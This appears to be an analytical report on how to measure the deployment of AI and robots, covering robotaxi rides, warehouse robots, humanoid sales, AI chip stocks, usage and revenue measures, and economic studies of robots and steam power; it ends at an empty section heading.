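Robotaxis are easier to assess because companies and regulators publish output as well as fleet size. The number of paid rides already reflects whether the cars are in use, how long they work and how fast they complete each trip. The main thing it leaves out is the human labour involved.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 3,000 cars and provided over 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars. They advise cars that signal for help but don't drive them. Staffing 70 posts day and night takes about 294 people working 40 hours a week.

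If a human driver completes two rides an hour, or 80 in a 40-hour week, the fleet did the work of 5,000 drivers, or about 4,700 after subtracting the remote assistants. That is 1.6 worker-equivalents per car, compared with at most 0.28 per humanoid in the high case above. The estimate leaves out the people who clean, charge and repair the cars, some of whom work for other companies. For example, the ride-hailing company Lyft maintains Waymo's cars in Nashville for a fee (Sriram, *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*).

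The amount of remote help is disputed. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven American self-driving vehicle companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to the office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour. Half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas, so an estimate that subtracts only American labour would overstate the labour saved.

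Waymo's filings in California partly answer Markey's question. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, or about four per 100 rides. The number of requests could be higher if assistants also advise cars that don't stop.

Waymo's rides have grown more slowly than its fleet. The earliest figures in the table below come from Reuters' *Alphabet’s Waymo robotaxi unit doubles its paid rides in three months*. The latest fleet figure comes from a safety recall reported in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

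| Date | Cars | Paid rides a week | Rides per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | about 700 | 100,000 | 143 |
| February 2026 | 3,000 | over 400,000 | at least 133 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | over 500,000 | at least 111 |

On these figures, the fleet grew 6.4-fold and rides grew fivefold. But Waymo announces rides in round numbers, and Sherwood News reported that it had already reached 500,000 a week by the spring. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, estimates that weekly rides in November were between 550,000 and 700,000. That would be 123–156 rides per car each week, so rides per car may have fallen or risen.

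California's data are more exact. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Waymo's results there changed as follows:

| Measure in California | Change |
|---|---|
| Miles driven | +18% |
| Miles with a passenger | about +5% |
| Rides | −3% |

Waymo's June recall covered 3,871 cars, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). By the November recall, its national fleet had grown by 16%. Total miles in California grew at a similar rate, but the share driven without a passenger rose from 41.1% in the previous quarter to 47.9%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet grew ahead of demand, that Waymo was using cars to prepare for new service areas, or that a pause in freeway driving had left the cars badly distributed. The data can't separate these causes. September was still a record month, with 50% more rides than a year earlier.

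Planned fleets are an even weaker guide to output. Waymo wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to Ramirez in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*. That fleet would provide 2.2 million rides a week at 111 weekly rides per car, or 3.1 million at 156.

### Amazon's million warehouse robots

Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot. Many of its robots are low, wheeled machines that slide under a shelf of goods, lift it and carry it to a worker, who picks out the item. They need little intelligence of their own because they can follow floor markers in areas closed to people while central software plans their routes.

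The speed term doesn't fit these robots, because workers used to walk to the shelves rather than carry them. It is better to compare how many workers a warehouse needs for the same output with and without the robots. If 1,000 robots let 100 people pick as many items as 250 did before, the robots do the work of 150 people, or 0.15 each. Simple robots can save a lot of labour, as in this hypothetical example, so a large amount of robot work is not in itself evidence of advanced AI.

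### Sales value and other alternatives to units

Sales value gives more weight to expensive robots, which may be more capable. UBTech sold 1,079 full-size humanoids for 820 million yuan in 2025, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). That is about $109,000 each. Unitree earned a similar amount, 868 million yuan, from roughly four times as many humanoids.

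Shipment value also grows more slowly than units shipped when prices fall. The average price of a humanoid robot in IDC's data fell from about $37,000 to $29,600 in a year. The figures below for the first half of 2025 are calculated from IDC's growth rate and prices.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids shipped | about 4,700 | about 25,000 | +432% |
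| Average price | $37,000 | $29,600 | −20% |
| Sales value | about $174 million | $740 million | about +325% |

If the price fell because makers sold the same robots for less, sales value understates growth in the supply of robots. If it fell because customers switched to smaller and simpler models, unit shipments overstate that growth. A quality-adjusted price index separates these two causes by following the price of the same model, or by estimating statistically how much buyers pay for features such as height and strength.

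If the same models became 10% cheaper, the rest of the 20% fall in average price would come from a switch to simpler robots. Dividing the growth in value by the change in the price index gives 4.26 ÷ 0.9 = 4.7, so the quality-adjusted quantity of robots would have grown by about 370%, less than units but more than value.

Even this measure reflects what buyers pay for, which may not be work. A university, for example, may pay more for a robot that can do a backflip. For factories, a more useful measure is the price of enough robots to match one person's output. If a Walker S2 costs UBTech's average price, works one ordinary shift and is 30–50% as productive as a person, that price is $218,000–$363,000. At 80%, it would fall to about $136,000 with no change in the price of each robot.

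| Measure | Advantage over units | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sales value | gives a toy and a factory robot different weights | falls with prices even if robots are just as good |
| Quality-adjusted value | removes ordinary price cuts | needs detailed data on models, and features are not work |
| Operating hours | leaves out idle robots | treats slow and fast robots alike |
| Tasks completed | measures output directly | is hard to compare between different tasks |
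| Interventions per hour | reveals human labour | improves if the company chooses easier tasks |

The trend in interventions can also depend on whether they are counted per mile or per ride. Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters, but stops rose from about 3.3 to 4.0 per 100 rides because the cars drove more empty miles.

For most purposes, the best starting point is the number of tasks the machines complete, along with the hours and human labour those tasks require. An analyst can then compare these figures with a person's output on the same tasks. Sales value is a better guide to the size of the industry, and unit counts are most useful for questions about factories and parts.

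### How to recognise a count that overstates work

Reports often list planned and ordered robots alongside working ones. The 潮新闻 report mentions BYD's plan to deploy more than 20,000 humanoids in 2026 and an order for 2,000 by the sewing-machine maker Jack Technology. UBTech reported 500 factory humanoids delivered in 2025 and aimed to produce 10,000 by the end of 2026. Delivered robots may still be in trials. MERICS's *UBTech* describes the company's partnerships with large technology firms as limited to pilots and concept tests, and Tam said that manufacturers were ordering robots partly to avoid falling behind competitors.

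Large totals can also be mostly the work of other machines and people. Figure's robots "contributed" to 30,000 cars by loading 90,000 parts, or three per car. Dividing the output by the number of robots and the hours they worked usually reveals this kind of exaggeration. If the resulting rate is faster than the robot's cycle time allows, as with AgiBot's tablets, the published figures can't all describe one robot doing one task at a time.

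A company that keeps announcing a larger fleet but stops reporting its output also deserves suspicion. Alphabet left weekly rides out of its results calls in July and October 2026, according to FutureSearch, while Waymo's fleet was growing. Lyft declined to give the size of its Nashville fleet or say how much the cars were used. Companies also keep good figures from competitors, so these omissions don't prove that the machines are idle, but an analyst shouldn't assume that every new unit works as much as the old ones.

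A few units with a known task and a paying customer can be better evidence of work than many units without either. In February 2026, after a year-long trial of three Agility humanoid robots, Toyota's Canadian subsidiary moved to a commercial agreement for seven, which unload boxes at its RAV4 plant.

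## How to account for capability delivered by software and the cloud

A count of robots can show only a little about the work they do, and it leaves out AI that reaches people without any new machine. The table below compares yearly installations of industrial robots with three measures of AI, to give an idea of how much the count leaves out. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines AI models' results on many tests into one scale. The time horizon, measured by the research group METR, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The last column gives the number of people who use OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT each week.

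| Year | Industrial robots installed | Best ECI score | Longest METR time horizon | ChatGPT weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 553,000 | – | – | launched in November |
| 2023 | about 541,000 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes | 100 million |
| 2024 | 542,000 | 142.3 | less than 60 minutes | 300 million |
| 2025 | about 603,000 | 154.0 | 320 minutes | about 800 million |

The robot figure for 2022 is calculated from Evertiq's *Global robot demand in factories doubles over a decade* (2025), which quotes IFR's president at the time as saying that 2024 was 2% below the record of two years earlier. The ECI scores come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the horizons come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Both start with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI announced the user numbers for 2023 and 2024. The figure for 2025 is calculated from Understanding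 AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), which reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about 50% more than a year earlier.

Robot installations fell by 2% between 2022 and 2024 while AI improved, so they were a misleading gauge of AI in general. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, yet installations rose by only 0.2% that year. METR's horizon grew about ninetyfold from 2023 to 2025, or more than seventyfold after METR later lowered its recent values by up to 20%. The ECI has no natural zero, so its rise of 28 points can't be turned into a percentage.

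The comparison also holds for robots in service, not just new installations. The operational stock rose by just under a fifth from 2023 to 2025, while ChatGPT's weekly users multiplied by eight. Ordinary expansion in China explains the 2025 rise in installations better than a delayed response to the language models of 2023 does.

Robot counts are therefore not a useful measure of AI in general. They could still be a reasonable measure of physical automation, because nothing in the other three columns involves moving an object. METR's tasks are computer work, and a model could reach a time horizon of a year on them without being able to move anything. The flat installations of 2022–2024 show that factories did not buy more robots, but the AI inside robots may still have improved.

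### Capability that arrives without a new machine

New software can improve machines that have already been sold without adding a unit to any shipment count. In 2025, Amazon introduced Alexa+, a version of its voice assistant built on large language models, and offered it on most of the Echo smart speakers that people already owned. Tesla sends new driver-assistance software to its cars over the air. An engineer can connect a new vision model to a robot arm that has been picking parts for years, provided the arm has a camera and its controller accepts outside commands.

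If N is the number of machines in use and c is what the average machine can do, the total changes by roughly

c × ΔN + N × Δc

Shipments are evidence of the work added by new machines, but not of the work added by software updates to machines already in use. Updates can add a lot when many machines are in use. The industrial robots installed in 2025 made up about 12% of those in service, so an update that made every robot 12% more productive would have added about as much work as the whole year's installations.

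Few industrial robots could benefit from such an update, though. Many have no camera, and many do a fixed job at a speed set by the rest of the production line. If only one robot in ten could benefit, the update would have to more than double those robots' output to add as much as a year of installations does. Updates probably matter more for speakers and cars than for factory arms. They will probably matter more for future robots, since makers now sell robots with cameras and computers that earlier models lacked.

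For machines that do get updates, an analyst should ask the maker how many run the new version and how many hours people use it, because a driver may own a car with the latest driver assistance and never switch it on. Updates can also remove capability. For example, Waymo's pause in freeway driving reduced what its cars could do without removing any car from the fleet.

People can also reach a new AI model through a phone or computer they already have. The 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week didn't need to buy a device for it. Meta AI and Google's Gemini each have about a billion users, according to Understanding AI. Phone shipments would have been much the same if none of these services existed.

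A cloud service needs hardware, but far less than one machine per user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the computing power of about 1.74 million H100s, a widely used AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to serving its products, which had around a billion users. That comes to one H100's worth of computing for every thousand or so users. They can share it because few of them are waiting for an answer at the same moment and one chip can work on many requests at once. A humanoid robot can't be shared this way, so a factory that needs boxes moved in ten places at the same time needs ten robots.

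### AI PCs and AI phones

In shipment reports, the label "AI PC" or "AI phone" usually refers to a part inside the device, so the reports don't directly measure how much AI reaches people through ordinary devices. An AI PC has a neural processing unit (NPU), a section of the processor that runs AI models with little power. Microsoft requires a Copilot+ PC to have an NPU that can perform at least 40 trillion operations a second. Under looser definitions, any PC with an NPU qualifies, which gives a much higher total for the same year. Research firms define AI phones in similar ways, some by processor speed and others by whether the phone can run a generative model without the cloud.

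Shipments of such devices can rise sharply even if no buyers want AI. Suppose people buy 200 million PCs every year and keep them for five years, so a billion are in use. Makers put an NPU into 20% of new PCs in the first year, 50% in the second and 90% in the third.

| Year | All PCs shipped | AI PCs shipped | AI PCs in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 million | 40 million | 40 million |
| 2 | 200 million | 100 million | 140 million |
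| 3 | 200 million | 180 million | 320 million |

In this imaginary market, AI PC shipments grow 4.5-fold in two years and AI PCs come to make up nearly a third of all PCs, even though total sales are unchanged and every buyer is replacing an old computer. Real buyers have also had reasons unrelated to AI to replace their computers. Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 in October 2025, and many older PCs can't run Windows 11.

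A better test is whether AI changes what people buy. If it does, we would expect owners to replace their PCs sooner than usual, or to pay more for a model with a fast NPU than for an otherwise similar one without it. These effects would show up in total PC sales and in the prices of matched models, but not in the number of AI PCs shipped.

Even a buyer who wants AI may hardly use the NPU. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run mostly in data centres, so a person can use them all day on an AI PC while the NPU does little more than blur the background of video calls. Someone with a ten-year-old laptop can use the same services just as much. Measuring AI use on the device would require records of how often the NPU runs and which programs use it, and shipment reports don't contain these.

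Most of a smart speaker's AI runs in the cloud, so a speaker sold in 2019 may gain a much better assistant in 2025. Speaker sales could fall for years while people used the assistants more and more.

### AI chip stock

Cloud AI still needs more of some kinds of hardware as it grows. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes specialised chips as the most important physical input to both training and running AI systems. The total computing capacity of AI chips in service is therefore a much better hardware measure of AI in general than any count of robots or phones.

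No official body counts these chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, estimates them from company accounts, announcements and analysts' reports. Because chips differ enormously in power, it converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e). If n is the number of chips of one type and o is the number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second at its peak, that type contributes

n × (o ÷ o of an H100)

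and the total is the sum over all types. One of Google's TPU v7 chips can do about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. This avoids the worst fault of robot totals, in which a vacuum cleaner and a welding arm both count as one.

Nvidia publishes its revenue but not regular sales of each chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides the revenue among chip types, using the company's comments to investors, and then divides by an estimated price:

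chips sold = revenue from that type ÷ average price

Through October 2025, excluding China, the model gives about 4.3 million chips for Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 2.54 million for the next generation, Blackwell. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed 4 million and 3 million for the same period. The model is about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell, but only 2% too low for the two together. The combined error is somewhat larger for computing capacity, because each Blackwell chip is more powerful.

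The evidence is weaker for other makers. Google buys its chips through Broadcom, so Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's revenue and estimates the price by adding a profit margin to the production cost. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts, and it is least sure of its figures for Amazon. In most of Epoch AI's 90% uncertainty ranges, the top is about twice the bottom.

American trade data offer a check that doesn't depend on these models. Most AI chips for American data centres are imported, usually inside large computers. Understanding AI reports that, over one year, the annual rate of imports in the relevant customs category rose at least 2.5-fold, from $200 billion to more than $500 billion. This supports Epoch AI's estimates only roughly, because the category includes other large computers and prices may have changed.

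Josh You (2026) estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that AI chip sales totaled about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of more than 15 million when the database opened in January 2026. Some of the growth rates Epoch AI has published since then describe new sales and others describe the accumulated stock, so they can look inconsistent. The doubling times in the table are calculated from the growth factors.

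| What is growing | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity sold each quarter | 2023 | about 6× | 4.6 months |
| Computing capacity sold each quarter | since 2024 | about 2.5× | 9 months |
| All capacity sold so far | average since 2022 | about 3.3× | 7 months |
| All capacity sold so far | mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6× | 9 months |

The two series are consistent. If sales grow at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, because recent sales make up most of it. Sales growth slowed from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year, and growth in the stock has gradually slowed in turn. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown in sales, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

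If the stock grew steadily at 2.6-fold a year, it would have reached about 32 million H100e by the middle of 2026. Published figures often get both the unit and the date wrong. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, August 2026) cites Epoch AI for "about 20 million AI chips" in the world's data centres. This is probably Josh You's estimate of capacity in H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The number of actual chips is smaller, because newer chips each count as several H100s. The date affects the article's forecast of 200 million by the end of 2028, since four nine-month doublings from 20 million at the end of 2025 would give 320 million.

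Epoch AI does not subtract chips that owners have retired. For robots this would be a serious omission, but the chip stock grows so fast that old chips hardly matter. At 2.6-fold growth a year, chips sold more than two years ago make up

1 ÷ 2.6² ≈ 15%

of the total. Even if owners had thrown all of them away, the stock would be only 15% smaller. This would change if sales levelled off, as robot installations did.

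### What the chip stock leaves out

Chips that a company has bought may not be in use yet. Epoch AI tries to count chips when they are delivered, but a data centre may then need months to install them and connect enough power. Josh You estimates that if this delay averages one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025, which leaves a fifth of the stock not yet running. The same delay would affect only about 3% of the world's industrial robots, because new robots make up a much smaller share of their stock. Installed chips can also sit idle, and sales figures don't measure that.

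The stock includes both chips that train new models and chips that run finished ones (inference). Computing for research and training is a leading indicator of capability because it comes before new capabilities, while inference computing follows deployment, rising as customers use a model. A company can also move chips from one job to the other without buying more.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew 4.5-fold in 2025, from 386,000 to 1,743,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Research and training used about half of OpenAI's computing that year and a larger share in 2024. If the 2024 share was two-thirds, capacity for serving users grew nearly sevenfold, from about 129,000 to 870,000 H100e. The growth in total capacity would then understate the growth in capacity for serving users by a third.

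The best-known AI developers own or use less than half of all AI chips. Epoch AI's middle estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI add up to 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, about 38% of the 16 million in operation. The rest includes chips that cloud companies rent to other customers and chips that companies such as Google and Meta use for other AI applications. The total is therefore better evidence about AI across the economy than about how much computing goes into the most advanced models.

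AI that runs on the device itself is also missing from these totals. Epoch AI's database leaves out Nvidia's chips for gaming and for self-driving cars, and IFR leaves out self-driving passenger cars, so neither total includes the computer on board such a car. Epoch AI's database also omits some data-centre chips, including those that Microsoft and Meta design for their own use.

A chip's peak speed is a poor guide to how well it handles some kinds of work. When an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks in many steps) works through a long document or a large program, the chip has to keep a lot of text in memory and fetch it quickly. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index estimates how many requests of this kind a chip can handle at once. In its standard case, each request has 262,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) already in memory and about 1,000 new ones to process.

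Measured this way, the total capacity of all AI chips sold grew 4.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026, while their peak computing grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Capacity grew faster because newer hardware has more and faster memory. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the estimate, adds that Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the capacity for agents but 50% of peak computing. A GB300, one of the newest Blackwell systems, has eight times the inference capacity of an H200, an improved version of the H100.

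The index is a theoretical estimate, and when Epoch AI tested it on the model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted output. The growth rate is still right if all chips fall short by half, but the true growth was slower than 4.6-fold if software is less mature on new chips than on old ones. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, because moving from the GB300 to Nvidia's VR200 should bring a gain of only about 2.2-fold per chip.

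Spending on chips also understates the growth in computing power. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. By its quarterly figures, spending rose 56% in constant dollars, from about $38.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $60.1 billion a year later, while the computing power bought rose about 2.8-fold.

### When the same chips do more work

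Software can make existing chips more productive, just as an update can improve an existing robot. According to *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025), a benchmark of how fast different chips run AI models, new hardware brings a jump in performance every year, while software improves every day. Programmers rearrange the calculations so that the chip spends less time waiting for data. Developers can also train a model that needs fewer steps to solve the same problem.

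Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that run all day, and each produces 1,000 tokens a second. An agent needs 500,000 tokens to fix a typical software fault, for which the customer pays $1. The data centre produces

10,000 × 1,000 × 86,400 = 864 billion tokens a day

which is enough for 1.73 million repairs. Better software then doubles the speed of each chip, and a new model needs only 200,000 tokens for the same repair. Competition forces the company to cut its price to 20 cents.

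| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 10,000 | none |
| Tokens a day | 864 billion | 1,728 billion | 2× |
| Faults fixed a day | 1.73 million | 8.64 million | 5× |
| Revenue a day | $1.73 million | $1.73 million | none |

The data centre does five times as much work, but the number of chips and the revenue are unchanged, and tokens rise only twofold. If customers had no more faults to fix, the company could instead do the old amount of work with 2,000 chips and buy fewer the following year, in which case chip sales would fall because AI had improved.

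The numbers are invented, but gains of this size have happened. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Better chips, better software, smaller models and thinner profit margins could all have contributed, so the fall in price does not directly measure efficiency. So far the gains have not reduced demand for chips, since quarterly sales of computing capacity still grow about 2.5-fold a year.

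### Users, tokens, revenue and surveys

To track AI that robot counts miss, analysts should combine the stock of chips with measures of use. Total use is the number of users multiplied by average use per user, and the available measures often capture only one of the two.

Weekly users are the best measure of how many people a service reaches, but a person who asks for one recipe counts the same as an engineer who runs agents all day. According to OpenAI figures for July 2026 reported by Understanding AI, only 17.3% of OpenAI's business users used Codex, its coding agent, but Codex accounted for 63.3% of the tokens that business users consumed. The average Codex user therefore used about ten times as many tokens with Codex as the average business user did with everything else. Among individual users, the ratio was about 28. If every Codex user doubled their use, OpenAI's token count would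 rise sharply while its number of users stayed the same. Adding up the users of several services also counts many people more than once.

Token counts track the amount of work more closely than user numbers do, and they also reflect the growth of agents. But tokens measure the length of text, and a longer answer is not always better. An agent that fails three times before succeeding uses more tokens than one that succeeds at once. As the data centre example showed, a better model may need fewer tokens for the same task. Tokens from a small, cheap model also count the same as those from the most advanced one. Token counts are most useful for one service over a short period, when its models and customers change little.

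Revenue shows that customers think the service is worth paying for. Exponential View, a research and newsletter business, put AI revenue at an annual rate of $345 billion in October 2026, 4.2 times the figure a year earlier. Anthropic's rate rose from $9 billion at the start of 2026 to $81 billion in October, according to the Wall Street Journal. These figures are run rates, which scale a recent period's revenue up to a full year, so they are not revenue already earned over a year.

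Revenue leaves out most of ChatGPT's users, because only about 8.5% of them pay for a subscription. It also understates growth in use when prices fall. A company's revenue can also change because customers move between rivals. Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and Understanding AI suggests that some of its customers may have switched to OpenAI. In that case, total AI use may not have slowed. Industry-wide revenue avoids this problem, but it must exclude payments between AI companies. When a customer pays Anthropic and Anthropic pays Amazon for computing, adding both payments counts part of the money twice.

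Surveys and payment records show how widely businesses have adopted AI. The American payments company Ramp publishes what share of 85,000 of its business customers pay for each AI service. Anthropic's share was 45% in November 2026, barely higher than in July, and OpenAI's had been flat since the middle of 2025. These figures alone might suggest that business use of AI was levelling off.

Anthropic states in the filing for its stock-market listing that customers who paid it in the third quarter of 2025 spent about ten times as much in total a year later. That is strong evidence that existing customers were using AI more, though higher spending could also come from more expensive services. Ramp's share doesn't capture this growth, because it counts a firm that pays $20 a month the same as one that pays $2 million. Ramp's customers are also not a random sample of businesses, and its records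 miss employees who use free services. A survey can include free use, but its result depends on who answers and on whether the question is about trying AI once or using it regularly for work. Any yes-or-no measure also stops rising once nearly all the answers are yes.

Researchers can sometimes look for AI in finished work instead. Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints (papers posted online before peer review) acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In biology, 17% of preprints acknowledged a language model. These figures are closer to deployment than subscription counts are, because the AI contributed to a finished product. However, they depend on researchers disclosing their use of AI, and disclosure habits may be changing as quickly as the use itself. An acknowledgement can also cover anything from corrected grammar to a proof, and only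 6% of the mathematics preprints in August credited AI with a substantial part of the research.

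## How to test whether counts track economic change

Economists test whether a machine count tracks changes in output, productivity or employment by looking at earlier cases. They check whether places or periods with more machines showed the expected change, and how many years it took.

Industrial robots are the obvious place to start, because IFR's records go back to 1993. In its simplest form the test is

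Δy = a + b × Δr + controls + error

Δy is the change in productivity, employment or wages in an industry or area, Δr is the change in robots per worker, and b is the effect of robots. The estimate of b is misleading if something else caused both changes. For example, car makers with booming sales may buy robots and also become more productive because they run their old plants at full capacity.

### Robots and productivity in 17 countries

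Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at work*, compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. To separate cause from correlation, they estimated what fraction of each industry's working hours robots could in principle replace. This fraction can serve as a statistical instrument because it depends on the kind of work, not on how well the industry is doing. If industries with more replaceable hours bought more robots and also became more productive, robots are a likely cause of the productivity gains. As a check, Graetz and Michaels looked at the years before robots spread and, according to their summary for the London School of Economics, found no significant link between replaceable hours and productivity growth.

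Graetz and Michaels concluded that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, a sixth of the total. Over 14 years, that makes output per hour about 5% higher than it would otherwise have been. Robots also lowered prices and raised total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital can't explain. They found no significant loss of jobs overall, but low-skilled workers' share of employment fell.

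Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2024) repeated the analysis in *Robots at work?* and found that these results depend heavily on industries that had almost no robots. The averages below come from their 2021 working paper.

| Industry | Robots per million hours, 1993 | Robots per million hours, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Transport equipment | 5.36 | 13.42 |
| Chemicals | 1.16 | 4.50 |
| Metal | 2.37 | 4.04 |
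| Textiles | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Construction | 0.01 | 0.03 |

If a worker puts in 1,800 hours a year, 13.42 robots per million hours is about 240 per 10,000 workers.

Graetz and Michaels ranked every industry in every country by its change in robot use, then used the rank instead of the change itself so that a few extreme cases wouldn't dominate the estimate. But a step from the 10th to the 30th percentile then counts as much as a step from the 75th to the 95th, although only industries above the 75th percentile added many robots. The estimate therefore can't show how much one more robot contributes.

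When Bekhtiar and colleagues kept only the industries that used robots, the effect on labour productivity halved and the effect on wages turned from positive to negative. In the working paper, they estimated that the total contribution to productivity was about a third lower, which would reduce 0.36 points to about 0.24. They also found that a second instrument, which measures how much reaching and handling an industry's work involves, is not a reliable way to isolate the effect of robots, because its relation to robot use changed direction in the smaller sample. For 2010–2015, they found a productivity effect of similar size, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Their results still support the claim that robots raised productivity, though less strongly, but no longer support the claim that robots raised wages.

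### Jobs and wages in American local labour markets

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared areas within one country. They followed 722 American commuting zones, each roughly a city and the surrounding area from which people travel to work, from 1990 to 2007. IFR doesn't count robots by city, so they estimated each area's exposure by adding up, over all industries,

industry's share of local jobs × industry's rise in robots per thousand workers

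If robots in car making rise by 10 per thousand workers, an area with 20% of its jobs in car plants gets an exposure of 2 from that industry, and an area with 1% gets 0.1. Acemoglu and Restrepo measured the rise in each industry mainly with European data, so that how well American plants were doing would not affect the measure.

The economists estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%, according to MIT Sloan, which puts the total loss at about 400,000 jobs. MIT News' *How many jobs do robots really replace?* puts the loss per robot at 6.6 jobs in the local area and 3.3 nationally. The national figure is smaller because robots make goods cheaper, which helps other industries and areas. It is also less certain, because comparing areas can't reveal a benefit they all share, so the economists had to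 calculate that benefit from a model.

Car makers had 38% of American robots, and Michigan had the highest concentration of any state. Anything else that hurt car towns after 1990 could look like an effect of robots. In a 2017 draft, Acemoglu and Restrepo addressed this partly by showing that the most exposed areas were not already on a different path before 1990. They also found that the effect of robots was distinct from that of Chinese and Mexican imports, offshoring and other information technology. These checks make the direction of the effect credible, but its size is less certain, since the draft's estimates for employment ranged from 0.18 to 0.34 points.

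Graetz and Michaels found no significant overall job loss using data from the same federation, so the employment effect may depend on the country or the method. The corrected wage results of Bekhtiar and colleagues agree with the American ones. Each study compares only the beginning and end of a period of 14–17 years, so neither shows whether a robot's effect appears in its first year or its tenth.

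Nearly all the robots in these studies repeated a fixed program, so the results are about automation, not AI. The estimates also can't be applied directly to later robots. Multiplying 3.3 lost jobs per robot by the 38,500 robots installed in the United States in 2025 gives a loss of 127,000 jobs, but many of those robots replaced old ones, and the factories were different from those of the 1990s.

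### Steam engines and British growth

Steam engines offer a much longer record. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated their effect on British labour productivity through growth accounting, which adds up the contributions of different inputs. The contribution of a machine is roughly

share of national income × growth in machines per worker + gains from better machines

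James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. The contributions below are in percentage points of productivity growth a year.

| Period | Steam horsepower at the end | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 35,000 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 160,000 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | about 490,000 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | about 1,670,000 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
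| 1870–1910 | about 9,660,000 (in 1907) | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam horsepower grew 32-fold between 1760 and 1830 with hardly any effect on the economy. The contribution peaked 80–100 years after Watt's patent.

The growth rate of the count did not determine the size of the economic effect either. Horsepower per worker rose by 3.9% a year in both 1800–1830 and 1870–1910. But income from steam engines was 0.4% of national income in the first period and 2.2% in the second, so the additional horsepower contributed 0.02 percentage points a year in the first period and 0.09 in the second.

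The long delay was mostly due to cost. Watt's engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, and for many purposes water wheels remained cheaper. A steam horsepower cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. By 1870, after better boilers had made high pressure practical, it cost £8. Even then, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power.

Growth accounting leaves out wider benefits, such as the freedom to build a factory away from a river. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg's *A General Purpose Technology at Work* links this freedom to the growth of American industrial cities in the late 19th century. Crafts thinks such benefits were negligible in Britain before 1850 and may have been much larger afterwards, so including them would strengthen the evidence for a long delay.

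The same accounting gives a surprisingly small effect for robots. At the average price of $31,000, the 4,664,000 robots in service in 2024 would cost about $145 billion. If their owners need 20% of that each year to cover wear and earn a return, robots earn about 0.03% of a world output of roughly $110 trillion. With the stock growing by 9% a year, the additional robots would contribute

0.03% × 9% ≈ 0.003 percentage points

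a year, or about 0.01 if installation triples the cost. Graetz and Michaels's estimate is dozens of times larger. The countries and years differ, but not by enough to explain such a gap. Robots may have let firms reorganise production in ways that were worth far more than the robots themselves. Or the estimate may credit robots with other improvements that the same industries made at the same time.

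### Electric motors and computers

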